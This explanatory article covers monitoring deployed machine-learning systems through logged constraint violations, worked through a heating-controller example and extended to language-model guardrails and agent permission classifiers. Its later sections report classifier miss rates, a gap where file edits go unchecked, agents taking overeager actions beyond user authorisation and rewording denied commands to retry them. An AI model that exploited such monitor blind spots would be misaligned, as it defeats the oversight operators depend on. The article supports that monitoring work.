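# Monitoring deployed machine-learning systems through logged constraint violations

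## What a logged violation is and what it may signal

Constraint-violation monitoring is a way to watch a machine-learning system after deployment. Operators usually set limits on what a learned model can do. For example, a valve controller has a maximum opening, a chatbot must refuse certain requests, and a program that reads X-ray images may reject any image outside the range its developers planned for. Software can log each time the system meets such a limit, and the operator can compare the count with the count from a period judged normal. A rise may mean that the model or the software around it has got worse, that conditions have changed, or that someone is misusing the system. These causes call for different responses but can all produce the same count.

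### Basic terms

A *constraint*, or limit, is a rule that a system's inputs, outputs or actions must satisfy, and that some program or device checks while the system runs. An *attempted violation* occurs when the check stops or alters an output, action or request that would have broken the rule. It need not be intentional; a faulty thermometer can cause a controller to produce one. A *breach* is a violation that nothing stopped and that took effect. The *violation log* stores both, with their circumstances. *A Model of Security Monitoring* (1989) distinguishes logging, which records information, from auditing, which analyses it. The distinction matters because logging violations gives no warning unless someone analyses the log.

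Interpreting a count also requires knowing the *exposure*, the number of occasions on which a violation could have occurred. The *violation rate* is the number of violations divided by exposure over a stated period. The rate from a period judged normal serves as the *baseline*.

Suppose a learned controller heats an office building and issues 10,000 heating commands a day. A limiter, a simple piece of conventional software between the controller and the boiler, clips any request above a set maximum down to that maximum. On a normal day it clips 20 requests, so the baseline rate is 0.2%. Then the count rises to about 32 a day, or 0.32%. Whether the rate has risen depends on exposure, the number of commands issued. If the controller had issued 16,000 commands a day, 32 clips would still be 0.2%, and the extra commands would account for the higher count.

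### Why a stopped attempt carries information

The boiler never exceeded its maximum on the day with 32 clips, but the extra clips still matter, partly because limiters can fail. Suppose this one misses one in every 1,000 requests it should clip. An excessive command would then reach the boiler about once every 50 days at 20 such requests a day, and about once every 31 days at 32 a day. An operator who counted only breaches would need many months to notice the difference, whereas one who counted clips would see 12 extra on the first day. These figures hold only if the limiter fails independently of the controller. If a single software fault can both inflate the requests and disable the limiter, breaches will come sooner.

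Clipping also means that the building receives less heat than the controller requested. If the building needed that heat, the rooms stay cold. The clipped request is evidence about the controller and its inputs even when the limiter works correctly.

### Three readings of a rise

*Degradation* is a worsening of the model, or of the data pipeline, software or hardware that serves it. In the office building, a thermometer works loose and begins to read two degrees low. Although neither the model nor the weather has changed, the controller computes larger requests from the false readings, and more of them exceed the maximum.

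Conditions can also change while every component works as intended. In a cold week, the building needs more heat and the controller correctly requests it. The University of York's guidance on robots and autonomous systems, *Monitoring RAS operation*, gives the example of a visual sensor that needs a minimum level of light. The system's safety case may assume there will be enough light, but that assumption can fail during operation, so the operator has to monitor it.

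*Misuse* is use of the system for a purpose its operator forbids, including deliberate probing of the limits. A tenant who wants a warmer office than the house rules allow might tape an ice pack to the thermostat. The controller then receives much the same false reading as it would from the loose thermometer. The two cases differ in the tenant's intent, which a temperature record does not contain.

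Any of these causes could raise the count from 20 to about 32. A statistical alarm can show that 32 clips exceed normal daily variation, but it can't identify the cause. If the thermometer is broken, an operator who blames the weather will leave it unrepaired, and one who retrains the controller on the bad readings will build the fault into the model.

The 2022 edition of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) safety guidance on autonomous systems distinguishes inputs that arrive during use within the intended domain, while another part of the system is failing, and during an attack. These categories match the three readings only loosely, because a change in conditions may also carry a system outside its intended domain. According to the guidance, a fault may also lead an operator to misuse the system deliberately to finish a task. For example, if a thermostat reads too high and leaves an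 office cold, the tenant may use the ice pack to lower the reading. The extra clips then come from misuse, but repairing the thermostat would help more than reprimanding the tenant.

### Drift

Changed conditions have a more exact description in statistics. *Drift* is a change after deployment in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. Write *x* for the inputs to the heating controller (outdoor temperature, indoor temperature, hour of the day) and *y* for the correct output, here the heat that the building really needs. P(x) describes how often each input occurs, and P(y|x) describes how likely each correct output is, given the input. Together they make up the joint distribution:

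P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x)

Either factor can change. *Covariate shift* is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. The cold week is an example, because freezing mornings become more frequent but a freezing morning still needs the same amount of heat. *Concept drift* is a change in P(y|x). If builders remove a wall and leave the top floor draughty, the same outdoor and indoor temperatures require more heat than before.

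A shift in P(x) is not necessarily harmful. The SCSC guidance points out that developers sometimes add synthetic examples of rare classes to their training data to balance the classes. The live data will then differ from the training data by design, but each output can still be valid, provided its input is consistent with the data used in development.

For a model whose parameters stay fixed, covariate shift can change the violation rate directly, while concept drift changes it only if its consequences change the inputs. Let f(x) be the request that the controller computes and *c* the maximum that the limiter enforces. The expected violation rate is the probability that f(x) > c when inputs follow P(x), which does not involve the correct output *y*. In the building, concept drift does affect the inputs, because the draughty floor cools down, the indoor readings fall, and the controller computes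 larger requests. A program that sorts incoming mail may have no such feedback, so it could missort more and more letters without logging any additional violations.

In practice the two kinds of shift often occur together. The SCSC guidance describes a diagnostic system that takes doctors' notes as one of its inputs. If the doctors learn that the word "unusual" strongly affects the system's decisions, they may change how they write. This changes how often the word appears, which is a shift in P(x), and may well also change what the word indicates about a patient, which is a shift in P(y|x).

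### Origins in computer security and process safety

By 1980, computer security specialists were arguing for records of refused attempts. In *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), James P. Anderson Co. advised a client whose audit data came from its accounting records. The company argued that records of failed log-ons would give security officers substantial warning of unauthorised activity and show at least where it came from. It proposed an immediate report whenever the failures from one port passed a threshold over time. Most systems of the day kept no such records because storing them for a large population of users took up too much of the machine's resources. The company also recognised that legitimate users who mistype a password end up in the same record as intruders, and that storing those near-correct passwords in a log is itself a security risk.

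Its method depended on a notion of normal use. In one illustration, the company counted five users' log-ons per hour on two days about 20 days apart. For each user, it squared the difference for each of the 24 hours and added up the squares. Three users scored 0, 8 and 11; the other two scored 41 and 107, and would probably have appeared in an exception report. Either a stranger using their accounts or irregular working hours might explain the high scores, and the score alone cannot show which. Dorothy Denning's 1987 paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model* turned the approach into a general scheme, with statistical profiles of normal behaviour and rules that flag departures from them. The official guidance document *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* also lists discovering repeated attempts to bypass protection, whether by users or by outsiders, among the goals of an audit mechanism.

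Refineries and chemical plants have a similar practice. The American Petroleum Institute's *Recommended Practice 754* sorts safety indicators into four tiers, from events with the gravest consequences (Tier 1) to measures of how well a site manages its safety work (Tier 4). Demands on safety systems fall in Tier 3. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022) counts such a demand as a near miss even when the safety system works. Its examples include a pressure safety valve that opens at its trigger point and an interlock that shuts off the feed to a polyethylene reactor when the pressure climbs too high. Both are essentially attempted violations, and the Center treats a growing number of near misses as a possible precursor of a serious release.

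CCPS also adjusts for exposure, but only in Tiers 1 and 2. It divides the number of events by total work hours and multiplies by 200,000, roughly the hours that 100 full-time employees work in a year. Work hours are easy to obtain and allow comparison between companies. But they would be a poor denominator for a heating controller, which can double its commands while the staff stays the same size. The number of commands is much closer to the number of chances to exceed the limit.

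Two of CCPS's cautions also apply to learned systems. Near-miss reports often increase when a company first sets up a reporting programme, which CCPS regards as a good sign because people have become more alert. An automatic log does not depend on anyone's willingness to report, but adding a new check will produce a similar jump even if the system's behaviour has not changed. CCPS also considers Tier 3 indicators too specific to a site for comparison across the industry. Similarly, a clip rate of 0.2% in one building is no standard for another with a different boiler and a different maximum, so it is more useful to compare a building's clip rate with its own past rates.

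### Monitoring practice in 2026

The broadest recent survey of the field is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It combines a literature review with three online workshops held in April and May 2025. The review started with 23 papers before the workshops and grew to 87, with a cut-off in June 2025. One workshop brought together 33 specialists from federal agencies, another 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and the third had 157 attendees. Reviewers sorted excerpts from the papers and statements from the workshops into six categories of monitoring. The table sets NIST's categories beside illustrations from the office building.

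| Category | What the operator wants to know | In the office building |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Do the rooms reach the right temperature? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Does every command reach the boiler? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Can tenants find out why a room is cool? |
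| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? | Is anyone tampering with a thermostat? |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws, standards and directives? | Does the boiler stay within emission rules? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Do many such controllers together strain the gas supply? |

A violation log can record problems from more than one of these categories. The loose thermometer is a matter for functionality monitoring and the ice pack is a matter for security monitoring. In a large organisation, different teams may handle the two. Each team could examine the same 12 extra clips and find an explanation within its own field.

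Rao and colleagues describe best practices, validated methodologies and common terminology as still "nascent". Among their findings that bear on violation counts, they list setting performance baselines and thresholds as a gap, and detecting degradation and drift as a barrier. Another barrier is the shortage of reliable correct answers for checking a deployed system's output, since such answers often come late, cost a lot or never come. Violation counts are attractive here because a limiter can clip a request without a correct answer. But a clip that records a request exceeding the limit does not show whether the request was wrong for the building.

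The survey records what practitioners and researchers consider difficult. It did not compare monitoring methods, so it does not show how well any of them performs. It focuses on generative AI but describes the concepts as relevant to other machine learning. Engineers already had automated tools for monitoring conventional learned systems, under the name MLOps, but Rao and colleagues judge that these cover only a small part of what more advanced systems require. Even a working detector does not settle how to respond, and one workshop attendee said it was unclear what the plan was once someone had found an anomaly.

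## The limits and checks that produce violation records

A violation count measures different things depending on which device does the checking. Engineers can place these devices at several points around a model. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) lists four things to monitor in a safety-critical system: the model's inputs, its environment, its internal workings and its output. The table lists the main devices and the events they can log.

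| Device | What it tests | What it does on failure | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input range check | Does each input lie within set bounds? | Rejects or replaces the input | Rejected input |
| Output limiter | Does the command exceed a maximum? | Clips the command | Clipped command |
| Validity checker | Is the output acceptable? | Runs the model again | Rerun |
| Safety switch | Can the system still reach safety? | Hands control to simpler software | Switchover |
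| Shield | Could the action lead to a forbidden state? | Removes or replaces the action | Blocked action |
| Safety filter | Is the command in the permitted set? | Issues the nearest permitted command | Correction and its size |
| Model assertion | Do the outputs make sense together? | Usually only records the failure | Severity score |
| Guardrail | Does the text fall in a restricted category? | Blocks, alters or flags it | Refusal and category |
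| Agent permission check | May the agent take this action? | Denies it or asks a person | Denial |

### Input range checks

An input range check runs before the model and compares each input value with a minimum and a maximum. Some bounds come from physics. For example, an indoor reading of −60 °C almost certainly means the thermometer is broken. Other bounds come from the data used to develop the model. In the simplest version that SCSC describes, developers store the lowest and highest value of every feature in their training, test and verification data, and the program accepts an input only if all its features lie within those bounds. The accepted region is a rectangle for two features and a higher-dimensional box for more.

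The box can contain large regions with no data. Suppose the heating controller's data cover outdoor temperatures from −10 °C to 30 °C and indoor temperatures from 15 °C to 27 °C. The check accepts an office at 15 °C on a 30 °C day, although the developers may never have recorded that combination. If they haven't, the controller's request is largely guesswork, and the check logs nothing. Adding features makes this worse. A round cloud of data that touches every side of its box fills 79% of the box in two dimensions, 52% in three and about 0.25% in ten. SCSC points to a method for finding large empty regions, which would let developers exclude them.

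The box can be too strict at its edges. An outdoor temperature of −10.5 °C fails the check, though the controller would probably handle it well. Developers can widen the box, but SCSC warns that the added distance is hard to justify, because a short step along one feature may matter more than a long step along another. Developers could also keep widening the box indefinitely.

After rejecting an input, the system can use the last good value, a constant safe value, a reading from another sensor or the nearest input that the data support. The choice affects which violations are logged later. For example, if a thermometer breaks and the controller keeps using the last good reading, its requests will look normal and the limiter on its output may never fire. The record of the rejected input is then the only sign that the thermometer is broken.

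### Output limiters and validity checkers

An output limiter, like the one that clips the heating controller's requests, checks only the size of a request, so it lets through a request for no heat on a freezing night and records no violation.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes three layers of control in nuclear power stations. An operational control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range while it continues to operate, and a shutdown system stops it if safety parameters still go out of bounds. The limitation system almost certainly reduces the demands on the shutdown system. A count logged at one layer therefore depends on the layers before it. If engineers tighten the limitation system, shutdowns may become rarer even though the control system has not improved.

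A validity checker can test how much an output has changed as well as how large it is. For example, it might reject a heating request that differs by more than 30% from the one five minutes earlier. If the output fails, the checker runs the model again, using the same input if the model has a random element and an adjusted input otherwise. SCSC finds this design attractive because it is simple, but a checker that gives enough protection may constrain the model too much. Ashmore and colleagues list the balance between protection and constraint as an open problem.

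Reruns can hide a deterioration if the log contains only final failures. Suppose the system allows up to three runs per command, each run fails independently, and the probability that a run fails rises from 1% to 5%. At 10,000 commands a day, first-run failures rise from 100 to 500 a day. Final failures, in which all three runs fail, rise from about one every 100 days to about 1.25 a day. An operator who logs every run sees the rise on the first day. The runs may not be independent, however, because a fault such as a broken thermometer would affect all three.

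SCSC also describes a design in which several models process the same input and a voter combines their outputs. Disagreement between the models is another event worth logging. But models that share much of their training data may make the same mistake, which leaves no disagreement to log.

### Safety switches and the Simplex architecture

A *fallback* is the simpler or safer behaviour that takes over when a check fails. In SCSC's third design, a learned model and conventional software run side by side, and a safety switch selects which one controls the system. The conventional software may perform poorly, but it is always safe, so much of the work of proving safety can focus on that software and the switch.

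The *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), is an influential version of this idea. Its switch tests the system's physical state as well as the command. Engineers first work out the recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can still bring the system to safety. The switch must act before the system leaves that region.

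Suppose the boiler water must stay below 90 °C. The simple controller turns off the burner, but leftover heat can still raise the water by 6 degrees, so the switch must act by 84 °C. If the water can also warm by 2 degrees between two checks, the threshold has to be 82 °C. An error in either estimate or a faulty thermometer can allow a breach.

The number of switchovers also depends on the rule for returning control to the model. If the model regains control as soon as the water cools below 82 °C, control may pass back and forth many times in an hour, so that one problem produces dozens of events. A lower return threshold, such as 78 °C, prevents most of this. If the fallback runs the boiler for six hours of the day, the model has only 18 hours in which to cause a violation, so the operator should divide the number of violations by the hours under the model's control.

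A switch to a backup controller is reliable only if the information that triggers it is accurate. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that must stay within a set portion of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check its position, and conventional guidance can take over at the boundary. A self-driving car is harder to guard because its checks usually need a learned perception system to locate other road users. If that system misses a pedestrian and the guard relies on the same system's output, the guard detects no violation and the log records no event, even though the car may hit the pedestrian.

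### Shields and safety filters

*Shields* come from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues start from a safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen. They combine the rule with a simplified model of the environment to form a game, and an algorithm computes which actions keep the system safe whatever the environment does next.

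The shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. If it acts before, it gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. If it acts after, it checks the agent's choice and replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. Only the second arrangement can record an attempted violation, because in the first the agent never has an unsafe action to choose. An operator using the first arrangement could log how many actions the shield removed, but that count reflects the situation more than the agent's behavior.

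Even when the shield comes after the agent, a high count of replaced actions does not necessarily mean degradation. If training does not penalize replaced actions, the agent may keep proposing them indefinitely. Both arrangements also depend on the simplified environment model, so the shield will allow a dangerous action if that model leaves out the danger.

A *safety filter* works with continuous commands, such as power or steering angle. It issues the permitted command closest to the one the model requested:

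u\* = argmin ||u − u_model||², over all u in U(x)

Here u_model is the model's command and U(x) is the set of commands permitted in state *x*. ||u − u_model||² is the sum of the squared differences between u and u_model. For a single command with a maximum, the filter does the same as a limiter.

When a limit applies to several commands together, the correction has to be shared among them. Suppose two floors of a building may together draw at most 100 kW, and the model requests 70 kW for one and 50 kW for the other, which is 20 kW too much in total. The nearest permitted pair is 60 kW and 40 kW, and the size of the correction is √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1 kW.

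Engineers often define the permitted set with a *control barrier function*, h(x), which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter permits only commands for which dh/dt ≥ −α·h(x), where α is a positive constant. As the system nears the edge, the filter lowers the maximum speed at which it can approach.

The size of the correction, ||u\* − u_model||, gives more information than a yes-or-no flag. Suppose the filter intervenes 20 times on each of two days, with an average correction of 1 kW on the first day and 15 kW on the second. The counts are the same, but the model's outputs were much further outside the building's limits on the second day. The direction of the correction, which a flag also omits, is useful because repeated reductions on one floor suggest a fault or a change there.

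The measure stays at zero until the model requests a forbidden command, even if earlier requests came close to the limit. If the commands have different units, such as kilowatts and litres per minute, its value depends on how engineers weight them. In some states there may be no command that satisfies every rule, so the formula has no solution. The filter should then hand over to a fallback and log a separate kind of event.

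### Model assertions

Unlike the devices above, which test one command at a time, *model assertions* can compare outputs with each other. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues introduced them in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020), borrowing from conventional programming, where an assertion is a condition that should hold at a given point in a program. A model assertion is a function that takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a score for how likely an error is. For example, if a car appears in one video frame, vanishes in the next and reappears in the third, the detector has probably missed it in the second. The assertion can flag this without anyone having to label the frames.

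Kang and colleagues tested assertions on four tasks with video, laser-scanner (lidar) and heart-recording data. The assertions found errors that the models made with high confidence, which a monitor based on the models' own uncertainty would have missed. Using flagged data to choose examples for people to label cut labelling costs by up to 40% compared with choosing by uncertainty. Automatically corrected labels improved model quality by up to 46% in relative terms.

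An assertion usually lets the output through, so under the definitions used here it records breaches of its rule. It finds only the kinds of error its author thought of. For example, a detector that labels the same lorry as a car in every frame passes the flicker test because its labels are consistent. Later work reduced the need to write assertions by hand. Kang and colleagues' *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) derives expectations from existing labels. Shankar and colleagues' system SPADE (2024) generates candidate assertions for language-model software from the history of developers' edits to their prompts.

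### Guardrails and refusals in language models

A *guardrail* checks the text that enters or leaves a language model and can block, alter or flag it. Many guardrails are classifiers, smaller models that sort text into categories. The AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using one model's outputs to train a competitor). A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged requests. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

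Anthropic has since changed the arrangement. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* covers Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Requests about biology or the development of frontier language models may now go to Opus 5, and those about offensive cybersecurity to Opus 4.8. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning receive no fallback. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user did not write may cause a block.

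According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a classifier refusal arrives as a normal response with the stop reason "refusal", so a customer's program that counts only error codes will miss it. The response usually includes a category, such as "cyber" or "bio". If a fallback model then answers, the final stop reason is the ordinary one for a finished answer, but the refusal still appears in a separate block and in the list of attempts.

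The fallback also reduces the number of requests that can produce a refusal. After a conversation moves to another model, Anthropic's software stores that choice for about an hour. Later requests that allow a fallback usually go straight to that model and produce no new refusal. If a classifier refuses the first of ten requests and the other nine go straight to the other model, dividing by all ten gives a violation rate of 10%. But Fable could have refused only the first, so the rate among requests it could have refused is 100%.

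The main model can also refuse requests, and Anthropic's documents differ on how these refusals appear. *Handle streaming refusals* describes them as ordinary text, whereas the *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* lists them under the same stop reason as a classifier block. A customer who wants to count them should send test requests and inspect the responses.

The same guardrail can produce very different fallback rates on different inputs. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the rate varied among independent tests and reached 100% on one of them, ProgramBench. That figure is not directly comparable with the 5% of sessions.

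Some limits produce no event that the customer can count. Fable 5 launched with a further restriction on requests about frontier language-model development. The model's documentation said that Anthropic would "limit effectiveness" for these requests without telling the user (Willison, 2026). After researchers and developers protested, Anthropic abandoned the covert policy and said it would make the safeguards visible (Goldman, 2026). Under a covert limit, a customer would see only worse answers, which look much like degradation of the model.

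### Permission denials for software agents

A software agent is a language model that carries out tasks by running commands and editing files. By default, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code asks the user before doing either. A denial counts as an attempted violation, but the number of denials depends on how closely the user reads the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who approve many requests stop checking them closely. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. A low denial rate may therefore mean that the agent behaves well or that users aren't reading the requests.

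Users can also create rules that allow certain commands without asking, which leaves fewer requests to deny, so denials can fall while the agent's behaviour stays the same. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created such a rule, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that in auto mode, a classifier takes over much of this work by reviewing each action before it runs. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that about 10% of one customer team's session transcripts contained a denial, and cites this as evidence that the classifier has a real effect. The figure does not show how many of the denied actions were dangerous.

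Error rates help to interpret such a count. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites Anthropic's own figures, which show that the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions in real traffic and misses 17% of overeager actions, which go beyond what the user authorised. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 actions are overeager. The classifier blocks 83 of them and about 400 harmless actions, for 483 denials. If the number of overeager actions doubles to 200, denials rise by only 17%, to about 565, because most denials are false alarms.

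These denials also come at the end of a two-stage process. Claude Almanac's *Auto mode*, an unofficial guide, gives a false-positive rate of about 8.5% for the fast first stage. An operator who logged first-stage flags would therefore record far more events than one who logged only final denials.

Actions that the classifier does not check produce no denial records. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, particularly because the classifier did not monitor file edits. The test used deliberately ambiguous tasks, so it does not measure the miss rate in everyday use.

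### Choosing limits worth logging

An operator could log violations of hundreds of limits, but most of the counts would give nobody a reason to act. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, offers a way to choose which limits to log. It requires a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe. It also requires *safety performance indicators*. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that each indicator compares a measured value with a threshold, and that the result bears on a particular claim in the safety case.

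Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with a self-driving car. The main claim is that the car will not collide with pedestrians, and a supporting claim might be that it keeps one metre away from them. A car that passes a pedestrian safely at 80 centimetres still violates the supporting claim. If one car does this too often, its sensors may be dirty or faulty, but if the whole fleet does, the design or the safety case may be at fault.

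For the heating controller, the safety case might include the claim that fewer than 0.5% of requests exceed the maximum, because its estimate of how often an excessive command reaches the boiler relies on that figure. A rate of 0.32% is consistent with the claim, though the rise from 0.2% still deserves attention. At 0.6%, the engineers must revisit the estimate even if the boiler has never overheated. With the link to a claim, they know in advance which part of the argument to re-examine.

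They must also decide how tight to make each limit. Suppose the controller's requests follow a normal distribution with a mean of 60 kW and a standard deviation of 10 kW, and then a loose thermometer raises every request by 1.5 kW. The table gives the expected number of violations among 10,000 daily requests for three limits.

| Limit | Before the fault | After the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 75 kW (tight) | 668 a day | 885 a day |
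| 88.8 kW | 20 a day | 32 a day |
| 100 kW (loose) | 0.3 a day | 0.6 a day |

The loose limit, 100 kW, is exceeded about once every 3 days before the fault and once every 1.7 days after it, so the operator would need weeks to notice the difference. The tight limit, 75 kW, produces over 200 extra events on the first day after the fault. But if the limiter enforces the tight limit, the building loses heat unnecessarily hundreds of times a day. The operator can avoid this by clipping requests at 100 kW and only recording those above 75 kW.

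Tight limits can also change the behaviour they measure. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a self-driving car with a very sensitive emergency brake must plan around it. The car may reject a safe manoeuvre because the brake would probably intervene. The number of recorded interventions then stays low, but the car drives worse.

Some developers deliberately accept false alarms. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block. The company made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so that a user who gets slightly past the classifiers would reach only low-risk material. The margin may be a sensible way to prevent harm, but it makes a single refusal weak evidence of misuse.

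### Drift in the check itself

Changing a check can change the number of recorded violations even when the monitored model stays the same. In June 2026, after researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless programming requests more often. In August, the company retrained its biology classifier to allow more harmless questions. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in testing. At that rate, the same users and model that had produced 1,000 fallbacks would produce 150.

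Refusal counts are also hard to compare between model versions. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but still trigger more readily than Opus 5's. A difference in refusal counts between these models therefore reflects changes in their classifiers and users as well as in the models themselves.

A learned check can also drift without any update. Its developers trained it on past data, and users may adopt new words or bring new topics. The effect on the count follows from a short formula. Let π be the share of actions that really break a rule, *s* the share of those that the check catches, and *q* the share of harmless actions that it blocks by mistake. The rate of logged violations is:

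R = s·π + q·(1 − π)

In the earlier agent example, π is 0.1%, *s* is 83% and *q* is 0.4%, which gives R ≈ 0.48%. If unfamiliar but harmless commands raise *q* to 0.6%, R rises to about 0.68%, and the log will contain 41% more denials although the agent is no more dangerous. If *q* stays at 0.4% but *s* falls to 50%, the agent completes 50 overeager actions per 100,000 instead of 17, yet R falls by about 7%, which an operator who counts only denials would take for a small improvement.

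The check itself needs monitoring. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues point out in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* that monitors for deep learning usually measure surrogates, quantities that stand in for a property such as correctness. They recommend testing each monitor before use, for example with artificially altered data that it should flag, and then keeping logs so that engineers can find missed failures and recalibrate the monitor. Recalibration changes the violation count, so the operator should record the date and run the old and new versions on the same inputs for a while.

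A fixed set of test cases will reveal an accidental change in the check's software, but not whether the check still works on new kinds of input. Testing that requires people to regularly review a fresh sample of both blocked and allowed actions. The sample must include allowed actions because *s* depends on violations that the check missed, which never enter the log.

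## What the log must record

When a limiter clips a request, it can either increment a counter or record the circumstances in full. A count is enough to calculate a violation rate if the exposure is known. To determine whether a loose thermometer or a cold week caused the violations, the operator also needs to know what the controller requested, what its sensors read and which software was running.

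### The fields of a record

The table shows one possible record from the heating controller. The maximum is 88.8 kW, the limit that produces about 20 clips on a normal day.

| Field | Example | What it helps the operator to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Requested output | 93.1 kW | How unusual the request was |
| Issued output | 88.8 kW | What the boiler received |
| Distance past the limit | 4.3 kW | Whether the excess was slight or gross |
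| Input | −6 °C outdoors, 15 °C indoors | Whether weather or a bad reading explains the request |
| Time | 14 January, 07:10:22 | What else changed just before |
| Model and software version | Model 3.1, pipeline 8.4 | Whether a rise began with an update |
| Limit version | Version 2, 88.8 kW | Whether a stricter limit explains a rise |
| Device or account | Thermostat 14 | Whether the events share a source |
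| Fallback | None | Which software was in control afterwards |
| Outcome | 20 °C by 09:30 | Whether the clipping did any harm |

If the log records a request and the limit it violated, the operator can calculate how far apart they were. A guardrail that compares a classifier's score with a threshold must store both numbers, because a refusal alone does not show whether the score barely crossed the threshold.

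The input can take up the most space. A full copy lets engineers replay it through the model. A summary, such as an hourly average, is smaller but may hide a single bad reading. A hash, a short code computed from the data, shows whether two inputs were identical, but engineers cannot rerun the model from it. If the controller also uses readings from the past few hours, the record must include them.

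The outcome is usually not known until after the event, so each record needs an identifier that lets someone add the outcome later. Many outcomes are never learned, and for those the field should stay blank, because a default of "no harm" would make the clipping look safer than the evidence shows.

### What the clipped value hides

If the log stores only the command that the boiler received, it can't distinguish between two faults that each raise the count from 20 to 32 a day. A loose thermometer might raise every request by 1.5 kW, or a software error might send a request for 600 kW 12 times a day and leave the other requests unchanged. In both cases, the log contains 32 entries of 88.8 kW a day.

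The operator can tell the two faults apart from the raw requests. Under the normal distribution used earlier for the controller's requests, clipped requests exceed the limit by an average of 2.9 kW before either fault. The software error raises that average to about 194 kW. The loose thermometer raises it only to 3.0 kW, because a small shift in all requests pushes more of them over the limit but barely changes the average excess. To find the loose thermometer, the operator needs the inputs, which would show one thermostat reading lower than its neighbours.

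*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance for operators of critical infrastructure, written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies. Operational technology means computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance recommends listing the AI components and any components that rely on them, then logging the inputs and outputs of all of these. In the office building, this would preserve both the controller's output, the requested 93.1 kW, and the limiter's output, the issued 88.8 kW.

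CISA also recommends logging the AI system under an identity separate from ordinary user and machine accounts. If the heating controller issued commands through the caretaker's account, the log could not show whether a command for more heat came from the controller or the caretaker.

### Exposure and ordinary events

Operators need a record of exposure to calculate the violation rate, but a daily total is often too coarse. Suppose a new version of the controller issues 2,000 of the day's 10,000 commands and accounts for 12 of the 32 clips. Its violation rate is 0.6%, compared with 0.25% for the old version. The operator can calculate this only if the system counts commands separately for each version. Comparing devices, accounts or versions of the limit also requires separate counts.

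Counts alone do not show whether the circumstances of a violation were unusual. Suppose 30 of the 32 clips occurred while the outdoor temperature was below freezing. The operator might suspect the cold, but needs to know how common freezing readings were among all commands. A random sample of 100 ordinary commands can give an estimate:

- If 94 of the 100 came during freezing weather, the clip rate was about 0.3% both above and below freezing, and the cold explains nothing.
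- If only 10 did, the rate was about 3% below freezing and 0.02% above it, so the cold, or something that came with it, probably matters.

The heating controller may not need sampling, since 10,000 commands a day at 200 bytes per record take up 2 megabytes and the operator could keep them all. CISA's example audit trail for a predictive-maintenance system includes all operating data, with timestamps, inputs and outputs. Sampling is more useful for cameras, where storage is expensive, and for chatbots, where each ordinary record may contain private text.

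The sample should be random. If the operator logs every hundredth command and the controller cycles through 20 rooms in a fixed order, every logged command will concern the same room. A 1% sample will contain only about two commands a day from a thermostat that produces 200, so the operator may want to sample rarely used devices more heavily. Each record should include its sampling rate so that analysts can weight it correctly. Otherwise, raising the rate from 1% to 5% would look like a fivefold increase in ordinary activity.

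### Repeated events from one cause

The heating controller issues a command about every nine seconds. If a thermometer sticks at a very low reading for ten minutes, the controller can make about 70 excessive requests in a row. That one brief fault can raise the day's count from 20 to about 90, far more than the loose thermometer causes.

One remedy is to group events into episodes and count both. For example, the operator might treat clips from the same thermostat less than five minutes apart as one episode. The five-minute gap is a judgement, and a longer gap could merge two separate faults. The log should keep the individual events so that analysts can regroup them later and see how long each episode lasted. Grouping also matters for statistical alarms, because many of them assume that events are independent.

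The log must also link retries of the same task. A software agent may reword a denied command and try it five times. If the log stores five unconnected denials, a reader can't tell whether one agent was denied five times or five agents were denied once each. A shared task identifier and an attempt number distinguish the two cases.

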